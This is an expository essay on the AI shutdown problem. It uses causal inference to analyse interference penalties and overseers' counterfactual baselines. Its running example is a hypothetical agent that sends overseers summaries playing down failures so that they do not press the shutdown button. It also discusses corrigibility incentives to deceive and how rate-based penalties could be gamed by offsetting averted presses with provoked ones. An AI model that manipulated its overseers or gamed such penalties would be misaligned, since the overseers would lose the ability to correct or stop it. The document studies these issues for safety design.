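# Why "how overseers would have acted" is a counterfactual rather than an interventional question

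## The shutdown baseline and the three kinds of causal question

In AI safety research, the shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when its overseers press its shutdown button and does not try to influence whether they press it. The overseers are the people entitled to press the button. A rule against influencing their decision needs a baseline for measuring influence, and the natural candidate is the decision the same overseers would have made had the agent behaved differently. Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about cause and effect from data, distinguish two kinds of question that are easy to confuse here. An interventional question is about what happens when someone sets a variable to a value, as an experimenter does. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case that in fact went another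 way. "How would the overseers have acted?" is counterfactual whenever it concerns an episode that has already ended, and experiments can answer such questions only in some cases.

H is 1 if the overseers press the button and 0 if they do not. An untouched button is poor evidence that all is well. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. A user who never ends the conversation may be enjoying it, or the chatbot may have steered the conversation so that she doesn't think of stopping. H is 0 in both cases, but they differ in how the user would have responded if the chatbot had behaved differently. The contented user would still have stayed, while the steered user would have left.

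Let A be the agent's conduct, with A = 0 for a default action and A = 1 for something that may influence the decision. The shutdown baseline is the overseers' decision under the default action. An interference penalty grows with the difference between the actual decision, H, and the baseline. A designer can subtract the penalty from the agent's reward or cap it with a hard constraint. The agent has averted a press if the baseline is 1 and H is 0, and has provoked one if the baseline is 0 and H is 1.

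### Where the problem comes from

The underlying requirement appears in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it. One condition is that the agent must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them. In the paper's formal model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It maximises one utility function if the button stays unpressed and another, which rewards shutting down, if the button is pressed. The agent therefore has a reason to steer towards whichever outcome has the higher expected utility. Suppose the default action is worth 10 if the agent keeps running and leads to a press half the time, while a deceptive action is worth 9 if the agent keeps running and cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. If shutting down is worth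 nothing, the default action yields 5 on average and the deceptive one 8.1. Deception yields more until the reward for shutting down reaches 7.75, but a reward set too high gives the agent an incentive to get the button pressed.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes the task as creating an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His agent has three options. *Leave* keeps the humans in total control of the button, and the agent expects a press with probability g. *Prevent* lowers that probability and *Cause* raises it. *Leave* functions as a baseline, though the paper does not call it one. But g is the agent's belief, before it acts, about how likely a press would be. It does not determine what these particular overseers would have done, on a day when the agent chose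 *Prevent*, if it had chosen *Leave*.

The baseline measures influence, but somebody still has to judge whether that influence was legitimate. Soares and colleagues also compare a manipulative action with a default by the probability that the shutdown button is pressed, and they warn that a lower probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an agent might take extra care to make a subagent corrigible, which could reassure its programmers and make a press less likely without manipulating them. Faults in the default action also carry over to the baseline. If the default is to say nothing about a malfunction, the overseers under A = 0 decide without knowing about it, and an agent that reproduces their decision has merely kept them uninformed.

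Soares and colleagues have a more basic objection to penalties. They argue that an agent with an incentive to mislead and a penalty for deception will search for ways to change people's beliefs that the definition of deception doesn't cover, and that a system running such a search is dangerous even if the search fails. A penalty on changes in H avoids part of this problem because it applies to any route that alters the decision, not just to a list of forbidden channels. But the agent now gains from every error in the baseline, which is an estimate of what the overseers would have done. How accurate that estimate can be depends on which kind of causal question it answers.

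### A model of the overseers

A structural causal model gives "would have done" an exact meaning. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model as having background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and variables of interest. Each variable of interest has a function that computes its value from its direct causes and the background variables. The model also includes a probability distribution over the background variables, which is its only source of chance. Once the background values are given, the functions determine the values of all the other variables.

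Take an agent that reports to its overseers at the end of each working day. The default action is to send the plain log, failures included. With A = 1 it sends a summary that plays the failures down. The background variable U is the overseers' state that day, and their decision is a function of both, H = f(A, U):

| Overseers' state (U) | Probability | Decision after the log (A = 0) | Decision after the summary (A = 1) |
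|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uneasy | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Content | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Alarmed overseers press whatever they read, and content ones never do. Uneasy overseers press after reading the log and hold back after the summary. The agent's conduct needs a function too; for the moment let it be the toss of a fair coin, which has nothing to do with U. (A fuller model would allow for overseers whom the summary makes suspicious, and who press only when A = 1.)

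U covers everything that affects the decision but has no variable of its own, such as mood, attention or a bad night's sleep. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) notes that every agent divides its environment into observed and unobserved parts according to what it can perceive, and gives the example of a physician who prescribes without seeing a patient's DNA, which other physicians may have access to. It adds, citing work in neuroscience, that people have limited insight into the causes of their own choices, so full observation is rarely possible when humans make the decisions. An overseer model will therefore nearly always have a U that nobody has fully measured.

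The operation do(A = 0) replaces the agent's function with the constant 0 and leaves the overseers' function and the distribution of U unchanged. Solving the altered model for H at a given value of U gives the potential decision H_0, and setting A to 1 instead gives H_1. The last two columns of the table show these decisions. Both belong to the same overseers on the same day, since they share one value of U. Only one of them is ever observed, H_1 if the agent sent the summary and H_0 if it sent the log. The shutdown baseline of an episode is H_0, and the simplest interference penalty is proportional to |H − H_0|.

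Averaging the potential decisions over U gives the probability of a press. After the log, it is P(H=1 | do(A=0)) = P(H_0=1) = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and after the summary, it is 0.2.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* lists the activity that goes with each level: seeing, doing, and imagining. One can ask questions about the overseers at every level.

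An observational question is about what happened, such as how often the overseers pressed in episodes where the agent took the default action. This is P(H=1 | A=0), which we can estimate from a record of past episodes. But this probability reflects both the effect of the agent's action and the circumstances that led to it. An agent that sends the summary whenever its overseers look troubled will send the plain log mostly on days when they are content. Presses will be rare on those days, but that doesn't show that troubled overseers would rarely press if they received the log.

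The interventional question, P(H=1 | do(A=0)), is how likely a press is if someone makes the agent take the default action, whatever it would otherwise have done. An experimenter can try to answer it by assigning the agent's action at random, so that the action doesn't depend on the overseers' state.

The counterfactual question starts from an episode with a known outcome. The agent sent the summary and the overseers did not press the shutdown button. Would they have pressed it if the agent had sent the log? The probability that they would have is P(H_0=1 | A=1, H=0), where A=1 and H=0 record what happened and H_0 is the decision they would have made after receiving the log. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives a medical example: nobody can re-run an experiment on subjects who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it. Likewise, no experiment can return the overseers to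 their state before they read the summary and show them the log instead.

The three kinds of question can have very different answers even when one model generates all of them. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case in which a drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Physicians prescribe it mainly to patients with a symptom that only resistant patients show. In the resulting records, 74 per cent of treated patients survive, against 32 per cent of untreated patients, which makes the drug look beneficial. But an experiment would show that 25 per cent survive if everyone has to take the drug and 40 per cent if no one can, which counts against giving it to everyone. Neither comparison establishes whether the drug would have saved untreated patients who died; in this model, it would have saved about 2 per cent of them. Bareinboim and colleagues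 can calculate all these figures because they specified the model's functions themselves. They also prove that, for almost every structural causal model, data from a lower level are not enough to answer every question at a higher level.

### One episode, step by step

Pearl's method for evaluating a counterfactual has three steps: abduction, action and prediction (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*). Suppose that on Tuesday the agent sent the summary and the overseers did not press the button, so A = 1 and H = 0.

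1. Abduction updates beliefs about U in the light of what happened. Alarmed overseers would have pressed, so Tuesday's outcome rules them out. The uneasy and content states keep their relative weights of 0.2 and 0.6, which rescale to 0.25 and 0.75.
2. Action replaces the agent's function with A = 0, exactly as do(A = 0) does.
3. Prediction recomputes H in the altered model with the updated beliefs. Uneasy overseers would have pressed on reading the log and content ones would not, so P(H_0=1 | A=1, H=0) = 0.25.

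For a day about which nothing is known, the corresponding figure is 0.4. The difference comes entirely from abduction, since the untouched button is evidence that the overseers were not alarmed. With a penalty of |H − H_0|, the expected penalty for Tuesday is 0.25. On a day when the agent sends the summary and the overseers press the button anyway, the penalty is zero, because in this model only alarmed overseers press after the summary, and they would have pressed after the log too.

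The agent's action can also be evidence about U. On Tuesday it wasn't, because the agent acted on a coin toss, which reveals nothing about U. Suppose instead that the agent reads its overseers' messages and sends the summary on exactly the days when they are uneasy. The overseers' function and the distribution of U are unchanged, so P(H=1 | do(A=0)) is still 0.4. But A = 1 now shows that the overseers are uneasy, which raises the probability that they would have pressed on Tuesday from 0.25 to 1. The better an agent targets the days when its overseers would have pressed, the more the average over all days understates how likely they were to press on the days it interfered.

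### Evidence that the agent's conduct produced

The question cannot be kept at the second level by adding Tuesday's facts to the interventional expression. The result, P(H=1 | do(A=0), A=1, H=0), is undefined. By the convention that Bareinboim and colleagues state, evidence written beside the do-operator describes the world after the intervention. In that world A is 0 with probability one, so the condition A=1 has probability zero. Dropping that condition leaves P(H=1 | do(A=0), H=0), which is zero for any overseers because it conditions on their not pressing.

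When the evidence is subtler, the interventional expression gives a wrong answer that looks sensible. Suppose the overseers write a remark, Z, before they decide. They write "satisfied" if they are content, or if they are uneasy and have just read the summary. On Tuesday, with the agent again tossing its coin, they wrote "satisfied". The counterfactual P(H_0=1 | A=1, Z=satisfied) is 0.25, by the same steps as before, but the interventional P(H=1 | do(A=0), Z=satisfied) is 0. Under do(A=0) the overseers always receive the log, so uneasy ones never write "satisfied", and conditioning on that remark selects only content ones. The remark depends on the conduct that the intervention changes, so it is no longer the same evidence about the overseers that it was on Tuesday. The counterfactual avoids this problem because abduction uses Tuesday's evidence before the action step changes the model, whereas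 an interventional expression conditions on the remark as it would occur in the changed model.

Evidence that the agent's conduct cannot have affected causes no such trouble. Suppose the overseers fill in a questionnaire about their mood each morning. Their answer W is the same whichever report arrives in the evening, so P(H=1 | do(A=0), W=w) is a sound interventional quantity for overseers in that mood. Before the agent chooses its report, it has only this kind of evidence, and it can compare the chances of a press under the log and under the summary without leaving the second level. An auditor who penalizes the agent for interference afterwards also knows which report it sent and what the overseers did. If the penalty uses that knowledge, it depends on H_0 given A and H, which is a counterfactual quantity. An agent that wants to predict the penalty when it chooses its report has to estimate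 the same quantity in advance.

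## A worked case: four questions about one set of shutdown records

The calculation for Tuesday relied on a table listing what overseers in each state would decide after each report. Nobody has such a table for real overseers. An auditor has to recover the shutdown baseline from records of what the agent did and what the overseers then decided, and perhaps from the results of a test.

Suppose the auditor has records of 1,000 working days of an agent like the one above. On 800 of them the agent sent the plain log (A = 0), and the overseers pressed the button on 200 of those days (25 per cent). On the other 200 days the agent interfered by sending the summary that plays down failures (A = 1), and the overseers pressed the button on 80 of those days (40 per cent). The agent chose when to interfere, and did so mostly on days when it judged the work risky. The auditor has also run a randomised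 test of the default action, in which the agent had to send the plain log on a random selection of further days, whatever it would otherwise have done. The overseers pressed the button on 30 per cent of those days. For now, we treat these figures as exact.

The auditor can ask four questions about the overseers' decision after the log:

| Question | Level | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often do they press on days when the agent leaves them alone? | Observational | 0.25 |
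| How often would they press if the agent never interfered? | Interventional | 0.30 |
| How often would they have pressed on the days when it did interfere? | Counterfactual | 0.50 |
| Would they have pressed on a particular day when it interfered and they did not press? | Counterfactual | These data leave it open |

The 0.25 is lower than the 0.30 because the agent left its overseers alone mostly on calm days, while the randomly selected days included risky ones at the usual rate.

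### The baseline on the days when the agent interfered

The summary made the overseers press less often on the 200 days when the agent sent it. The auditor might conclude the opposite by comparing the 40 per cent press rate with either of the two rates already at hand, 25 and 30 per cent.

The correct baseline follows from one rule, which Brulé (2018), in *Causal programming*, calls consistency: if the agent in fact sent the log, then the overseers' actual decision is the decision they would have made on receiving the log. The 800 days without interference therefore show H_0 directly, and the press rate for H_0 on those days is 0.25. The test gives the press rate for H_0 over all kinds of day, which is 0.30. That overall rate is a weighted average of the rates on the two groups of days:

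P(H_0=1) = P(A=0) × P(H_0=1 | A=0) + P(A=1) × P(H_0=1 | A=1)

0.30 = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × P(H_0=1 | A=1)

P(H_0=1 | A=1) = (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.2 = 0.50

The test implies 300 presses in 1,000 days of plain logs. The 800 days that the agent left alone account for 200 of them, so the other 100 must fall on the 200 days when it interfered. The overseers would therefore have pressed on half of those 200 days, but they actually pressed on 40 per cent of them after the summary.

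Statisticians know this kind of quantity from evaluating treatments. *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) describes a patient who has had a painful course of serum and wonders what his chances would have been on a lower dose. The average result of the lower dose in a random group of patients does not answer his question, because doctors gave the high dose to people they judged to need it, and those people may respond differently. The agent likewise sent overseers its summary on days it had judged to need one.

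Selection of this sort can hide a large effect. Bareinboim and colleagues, in their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, describe a casino with two machines. Gamblers win 15 per cent of the time on the machine they feel drawn to and would win 45 per cent of the time on the other. Each machine attracts half the gamblers, so an inspector who assigns machines by coin toss should see a win rate of 30 per cent on both. The subtraction used above recovers the win rate on the machine gamblers are not drawn to: (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15) / 0.5 = 0.45.

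It works because there are only two actions. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, note that with a binary action, experiments determine this quantity however the other variables are causally related. If the agent had sent the summary on 100 of its 200 days and stayed silent on the other 100, the same test would show only that the log would have led to a press on 100 days across the two groups, which might be split 50 and 50 or 90 and 10.

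### How far to trust the 0.50

Dividing by 0.2 multiplies every error in the test result by five, and the multiplier is larger for an agent that interferes less often. If the true press rate under the default action were 0.28 rather than 0.30, the baseline for the interfered days would drop from 0.50 to 0.40, which would mean the summary had no net effect. A test lasting 1,000 days, as long as the records, has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which becomes about 7 points in the baseline. The 95 per cent interval then runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.64, so even a test this long could not establish that the summary reduced presses.

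The derivation also assumes that the records and the test cover similar days and similar overseers. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, derive the same formula for medical treatments and then warn that this assumption is very hard to believe. They cite a trial of arthritis drugs whose two halves followed nearly identical protocols, one comparing lumiracoxib with naproxen and the other with ibuprofen. The patients in the two halves differed in important ways from the start, and outcomes differed even between the two groups that took lumiracoxib. Overseers who know a test is under way may read more carefully than usual, which would break the assumption.

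We can partly check the test's press rate against the records. The overseers pressed after the log on 20 per cent of all recorded days and refrained after the log on 60 per cent. If the test and the records describe the same population, the press rate in the test must lie between 0.20 and 0.40, because any other rate would require a negative number of days of some kind. A rate of 0.45, for example, would mean something had gone wrong. The test's rate of 0.30 is within the range, but many wrong figures would be too.

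With better records, the auditor could do without the randomised test. Shpitser and Pearl show that it is enough to record every factor that influences both the agent's choice and the overseers' decision. Suppose the records grade each day as risky or routine, and the agent interfered on 150 of the 250 risky days and 50 of the 750 routine ones. On the days without interference, the overseers pressed on 60 of the 100 risky days and 140 of the 700 routine ones, or 60 and 20 per cent. Applying those rates to the days with interference gives 90 presses on the risky days and 10 on the routine ones, which is 100 presses in 200 days, or 0.50 again. This works only if, among days with the same grade, the agent's choice is unrelated to what the overseers would have done. If the agent also reads their messages and sends the summary on risky days when they already sound worried, the calculation puts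 the baseline too low. The randomised test works even if nobody recorded what the agent reacts to.

### One day out of two hundred

On 120 days in the records, the agent sent the summary and the overseers did not press. The auditor knows that the log would have led to a press on 100 of the 200 days with interference, but not how many of those 100 are among the 120. The overseers who pressed after the summary might also have pressed after the log, or most of them might not have. For any one of the 120 days, the probability that the log would have led to a press could therefore be anything from one in six to five in six.

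More days of the same kind would not help, because each one adds a decision after the summary or a decision after the log, and the missing information is how the two are related on the same day. The 0.50, by contrast, required only a total for one kind of decision.

### What makes a baseline question counterfactual

Under Shpitser and Pearl's test, a question is interventional if every quantity in it belongs to the same hypothetical world, with one setting of the agent's conduct. "How often would the overseers press if the agent never interfered?" is interventional because it concerns only the world in which the agent always sends the log.

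A baseline question can fail the test for two separate reasons. One is that it concerns the decision after the log but uses as evidence what the agent actually did, or something that resulted from it. The other is that it compares the decision after the log with the decision after the summary in the same episode. The 0.50 is the rate of H_0 alone on days when A was 1, so it is counterfactual only because of the evidence. The probability that H_0 and H_1 differ on a day we know nothing about is counterfactual only because of the comparison. The question about a single day is counterfactual for both reasons. Its evidence includes the overseers' decision not to press, which resulted from what the agent did. That decision was H_1, so using it as evidence about H_0 requires knowing the joint distribution of H_0 and H_1.

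An auditor can get round one of the two reasons more easily than the other, because evidence from before the agent acted can sometimes replace evidence about its conduct. Dawid and Senn reject counterfactuals but derive the formula that gives 0.50 by treating a patient's intention to take a treatment as a characteristic that exists before anyone receives anything. In the shutdown case, this characteristic is the agent's intention to send the summary. An experimenter can record that intention, then override it and make the agent send the log. This test directly answers an ordinary interventional question, "how often do overseers press after the log on days when the agent meant to interfere?" Pearl's side and Dawid's agree on the value of 0.50 but disagree about what kind of quantity it is.

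No such substitution works in general for comparing two decisions. Dawid and Senn prove that data on the separate decisions fix their joint distribution only if, for every kind of case that can be told apart beforehand, at least one of the two decisions is certain. In the example, the overseers would have to be sure to press after the log, say, or sure not to press after the summary, on every kind of day, which would leave little reason to ask them.

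### Three penalties

An interference penalty is as hard to estimate as the quantity it is based on. A designer could penalise the agent for the difference between the press rates with and without interference. This rate penalty is interventional. For the agent's conduct as a whole, it requires only the overall press rate in the records, 28 per cent, and the rate from the test, 30 per cent. The penalty is therefore 0.02 per day, or 0.10 for each day the agent interfered, because the whole difference arises on those days, which make up 20 per cent of the total.

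A reversal penalty instead penalizes the agent for the expected share of decisions that interference reverses, P(H_0 ≠ H_1). It is counterfactual even when the agent computes it before acting, because it depends on both H_0 and H_1 in the same episode. A case penalty, like the one worked out for Tuesday, penalizes the agent for the probability that interference reversed this particular decision, given what the agent did and how the overseers responded. Averaging the case penalty over the responses the agent might get gives the expected share of reversals, given what the agent knows when it acts.

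The penalty |H − H_0| leads to the reversal and case penalties because of the absolute value. If the penalty were H_0 − H, the agent would be penalized 1 for an averted press and rewarded 1 for a provoked one. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so the expected penalty for sending the summary would be the press rate after the log minus the press rate after the summary, and experiments could measure both rates. But the agent could then offset the presses it averts with presses it provokes on other days. The absolute value prevents this, but it makes the expected penalty depend on which days a press would follow the log and which days one would follow the summary.

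### The case for deciding beforehand

The most serious objection to counterfactual penalties is that an agent has no use for them when it makes a choice. Dawid and Senn make this argument about doctors. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient knows some of the patient's characteristics and how often similar patients recover with and without treatment. If she always picks the option with the higher recovery rate, more of her patients recover than under any other rule that uses the same information. Guessing at characteristics she hasn't observed doesn't help, because averaging over the guesses gives her the same rates. A patient's pair of potential responses, one with treatment and one without, is another unobserved characteristic, and they think it may not exist unless the universe is deterministic. They call an approach that bases decisions on this pair "dangerously misguided".

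An agent choosing a report is in the doctor's position. Let W now stand for everything the agent has observed so far, not just the overseers' morning questionnaire. Press rates given W are still interventional, because the report cannot affect W. Carey and Everitt's model of the shutdown problem has the same restriction. It lists the variables the agent can observe when making each decision, and none of them can be a consequence of that decision. An agent given a rate penalty for each W does not need to know what would have happened on a day that went differently.

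This also removes the selection that separated 0.50 from 0.30. Once W contains everything the agent reacts to, the agent's choice gives no further information about the overseers. Among days with the same W, the press rate after the log is therefore the same on days when the agent would interfere as on other days. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a matching result for agents in general. An agent that takes its own inclination into account can do better than one that relies on experimental averages, but only if an unobserved factor influences both the inclination and the outcome.

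So the objection is right about an agent that decides beforehand and is penalized according to rates, and a designer who is content with a rate penalty can keep the whole problem at the second level. In practice, a long input never recurs exactly, so experimenters have to pool days they consider alike. If the agent reacts to a difference within the pool, an unobserved factor again affects the results. This is an estimation problem, which better experiments reduce.

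### The same press rate with different decisions

What a rate penalty gives up shows in a second example. In a large randomised experiment, overseers press on 30 per cent of days after the log and on 30 per cent of days after a new kind of summary. The rate penalty for sending the summary is zero. Here are three ways in which the decisions could line up, per 100 days:

| Relation between the two decisions | Press after either report | Averted presses | Provoked presses | No press after either | Decisions reversed |
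|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses fall on the same days | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| The two decisions are unrelated | 9 | 21 | 21 | 49 | 42 |
| Presses never fall on the same day | 0 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

Every row has 30 presses after the log and 30 after the summary, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the rows. Dawid and Senn show that, in general, the share of reversed decisions is at least the difference between the two press rates, and at most the smaller of the sum of the press rates and the sum of the rates of not pressing. Here the range is 0 to 0.60. *Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments* (2026) makes the same point about medicine: collecting the responses to treatment and to no treatment separately hides how they are related, and an average effect may be the wrong measure when the worst case is what matters.

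Someone relying on the button would care a lot which row is true. In the first, the summary changes nothing. The second would result from a summary so garbled that the overseers press at random three times in ten. They would then have lost control of the agent, even though the count would be the same. In the third, the summary might reassure them whenever the log would have alarmed them, and alarm them on days when the log would not have.

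A defender of rates can answer part of this well. If the presses after the log occur on risky days and those after the summary on routine ones, an experiment that records the risk will show the press rate falling on risky days and rising on routine ones. A rate penalty computed separately for each kind of day will detect both changes. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, prove a similar general result about treatments that harm some patients. Given the same experimental and observational data, a counterfactual analysis can establish that a treatment harmed anyone only if an interventional analysis can too, provided the interventional analysis also looks separately at people who did and did not intend to take the treatment. In the 1,000 days of records, the fall from 50 to 40 per cent on the days when the agent chose to interfere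 is enough to show, under either analysis, that the agent averted some presses.

Their theorem covers whether some harm can be proven, not how much harm there was. In the example with equal press rates, if nothing recorded beforehand separates the days, neither analysis can prove that even one press was averted, although the data are compatible with 30 averted and 30 provoked in every hundred. A penalty that requires proof of harm would be zero in that case. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether reversals that no record could have predicted matter.

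Dawid and Senn think they do not, and in medicine their argument is strong. A recovery is worth the same whoever recovers, so a rule that accepts fewer recoveries in order to avoid reversals makes patients worse off. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) argues that where the outcome is death, a policy chosen on counterfactual grounds will in general let more people die. But the argument applies only to outcomes that are good or bad wherever they occur, and a press of the shutdown button isn't one. The aim is for overseers to press the button when they see reason to, not as often or as rarely as possible, so a press provoked on a harmless day does not make up for one prevented on a dangerous day.

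An interventionist could instead measure something that does have a fixed value, such as the damage the agent causes on days when nobody stops it. If the overseers notice dangers that appear in no record, preventing them from pressing the button should lead to more damage, and a randomised experiment can compare the damage after logs with the damage after summaries. This would catch many harmful reversals, but only after the damage had occurred, and a shutdown button is meant to stop the agent before that. It would also miss cases where the overseers' judgement is no better than chance but the decision is still theirs to make. Overseers can rationally prefer that their own decision stand. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that preferences over pairs of potential outcomes can form a coherent basis for decisions, and argues, against Dawid and Senn,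 that statisticians should not prescribe a decision-maker's preferences.

A designer who wants to penalize reversals must assume something about how the two decisions are related. Under monotonicity, the assumption that interference never provokes a press, equal press rates imply that no decision was reversed, so the penalty for the new summary is zero. If the designer assumes that the two decisions are independent, the expected penalty is 0.42 each time the agent sends the new summary. The experiment's results are consistent with both assumptions.

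## Two models of the same overseers that no experiment can tell apart

Monotonicity and independence are only two of the ways the overseers' two decisions might be related. The records and the test are consistent with a range of others. To find out how wide this range is, we can sort overseers by how they would respond to each report.

### Four response types

However many background variables a model of the overseers has, two possible reports and a yes-or-no decision allow only four patterns of response. The table gives each pattern's share of the 200 days on which the agent interfered. On those days the overseers pressed at a rate of 0.40 after seeing the summary, and would have pressed at a rate of 0.50 after seeing the log. In the table, q is the share of days on which they would press after either report.

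| Response type | After the log (H_0) | After the summary (H_1) | Effect of the summary | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press | 1 | 1 | None | q |
| Press only if left alone | 1 | 0 | Averts a press | 0.50 − q |
| Press only if interfered with | 0 | 1 | Provokes a press | 0.40 − q |
| Never press | 0 | 0 | None | 0.10 + q |

A type describes the overseers on one particular day, so the same people can be one type on Monday and another on Tuesday.

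The data do not determine the four shares. The shares add up to one, so three of them are free to vary, but the data supply only two equations, which leaves one number, q, open. The press rate after the log is the share who always press plus the share who press only if left alone. The press rate after the summary is the share who always press plus the share who press only if interfered with. Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*, do the same count for any two-valued cause and effect. In their extreme example, translated to overseers, presses follow half of all logs and half of all summaries. The overseers could be an equal mixture of those who always press and those who never do, in which case the summary changes nothing, or an equal mixture of the other two types, in which case it reverses every decision.

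The answer of 0.25 for Tuesday depended on the table having no overseers who press only if interfered with. If we allow for such overseers but keep the same press rates, 0.4 after the log and 0.2 after the summary, the probability that the log would have led to a press on Tuesday can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.50.

### Building the two models

A full model has to cover all 1,000 days in the records. In both of the models below, a background variable makes the agent interfere on one day in five. On the other days, both models have the same mixture of overseers: 15 per cent always press, 10 per cent press only if left alone and 75 per cent never press. (The split between the 15 and the 10 is arbitrary, because nobody has tried the summary on those days.) The models differ only on the days when the agent interferes:

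| Response type | Monotone model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Always press | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Press only if left alone | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Press only if interfered with | 0 | 0.20 |
| Never press | 0.50 | 0.30 |

In the monotone model, the summary never causes an overseer to press. In the independent model, what an overseer would do after one report gives no information about what they would do after the other, so the share who always press is 0.50 × 0.40.

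Both models reproduce the records. On days when the agent leaves its overseers alone, they press at a rate of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, which gives 200 presses in 800 days. On days when it interferes, they press at a rate of 0.40 + 0 in the monotone model and 0.20 + 0.20 in the independent one. Both give 80 presses in 200 days. Both models also reproduce the randomised test. After the log, the overseers on interfered days would press at a rate of 0.50, which is 0.40 + 0.10 in the monotone model and 0.20 + 0.30 in the independent one, so the rate over all days is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.30.

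Both models also predict the same results for experiments that nobody has run. If an experimenter made the agent send the summary every day, the press rate would be 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.20 in both. If the experimenter waited until the agent intended to send the summary and then made it send the log, the rate would be 0.50 in both. An experiment, like the records, shows only one of the two decisions on any day.

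Yet the summary reversed 20 of the 200 decisions in the monotone model and 100 in the independent one. On the 120 days when the overseers read the summary and did not press, reading the log instead would have led them to press on 20 days in the monotone model and 60 in the independent one.

If an auditor gives overseers the log after they have responded to the summary, they read it knowing what the summary left out, which could alarm them more than the log alone would have. If the auditor instead gives the log to one overseer and the summary to a colleague, the two decisions come from different people. The first design shows how the same overseers would have responded to each report alone only if the auditor assumes that reading the summary did not affect their response to the log. The second requires the assumption that the two colleagues were in the same state that day.

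### How far apart admissible models can be

None of the four shares can be negative, so q lies between 0 and 0.40. Overseers did not press after the summary on 0.60 of the interfered days, and on 0.50 − q of the interfered days they did not press but would have pressed after the log. The probability that they would have pressed after the log, given that they did not press after the summary, is therefore (0.50 − q) / 0.60, which gives the range already found, from one in six to five in six. The share of reversed decisions is the sum of the shares of the two types that the summary affects, (0.50 − q) + (0.40 − q) = 0.90 − 2q.

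| Model | q | Probability of a press after the log, given the summary and no press | Share of decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 0.40 | 0.167 | 0.10 |
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nobody presses after both reports | 0 | 0.833 | 0.90 |

Under independence, the single-day probability always equals the baseline rate, here 0.50, because the decision after the summary is no evidence about the decision after the log. The reversed share is also 0.50, but only because of the numbers used in this example.

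Each value of q from 0 to 0.40 corresponds to an admissible model, so no better analysis of the same data can narrow these ranges. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) calls this approach partial identification, in which the analyst reports the range that the data and a few defensible assumptions allow, then shows how much each further assumption would narrow it. The method has long been applied to counterfactuals. Shpitser and Pearl credit Balke and Pearl (1994) with a technique for bounding counterfactual probabilities and with the twin network, a diagram in which two copies of a model represent the actual and hypothetical worlds and share their background variables. Maringgele counts Tian and Pearl (2000) among the classical sources of bounds on quantities like those in the table.

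The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both occurred. If the cause is the summary and the outcome is an untouched button, this is the single-day probability in the table. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the share of cases in which the outcome would occur with the cause but not without it, which here is the share of overseers who press only if left alone. Bareinboim and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, this share is at least the outcome's rate with the cause minus its rate without it. In our records, untouched buttons follow 60 per cent of summaries and 75 per cent of logs, so the difference is −0.15 and the bound is useless, because the agent chose which days to interfere on. For the interfered days alone, the two rates are 0.60 and 0.50, so the bound is 0.10, as in the monotone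 model.

All these limits assume that the baseline is exactly 0.50, but a test of 1,000 days can only place it between about 0.36 and 0.64. The single-day probability could be as low as 0 if the baseline is 0.36, and as high as 1 if it is 0.64, so the auditor would learn nothing about a single day from that test. A longer test would narrow the range towards 0.167 to 0.833, but no test could narrow it further.

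### The causal hierarchy theorem

The same problem arises for almost every structural causal model. Bareinboim and colleagues say that a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy collapses to a lower one, relative to a given model, if every model with the same observable variables that agrees with the given model on all lower-level questions also agrees with it on all higher-level questions. If the counterfactual level collapsed to the interventional level for our overseers, an auditor could build any model that fitted all possible experiments and trust its answer about Tuesday.

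The causal hierarchy theorem rules out a collapse between levels in nearly all cases. It uses a space with finitely many dimensions, in which each point represents a group of models that agree on every counterfactual question. The points where any level collapses to a lower one form a set of Lebesgue measure zero, meaning that the set has no volume, just as a line has no area. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would therefore have zero probability of showing a collapse.

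The proof for the two upper levels relies on small changes that no experiment could detect. Out of every hundred days, we can take one on which our overseers would press whether or not they were interfered with and one on which they would not press in either case, and swap what they would do after the summary. On the first day they would now press only if left alone, and on the second only if interfered with. Both press rates stay the same, but q falls by 0.01 and the share of reversed decisions rises by 0.02.

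"Almost never" allows for exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that the interventional level never collapses to the observational one without further assumptions, while the counterfactual level collapses to the interventional one in some models. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which a coin toss determines one variable and a second variable copies the first. Overseers who press after every log and never after a summary would be another example.

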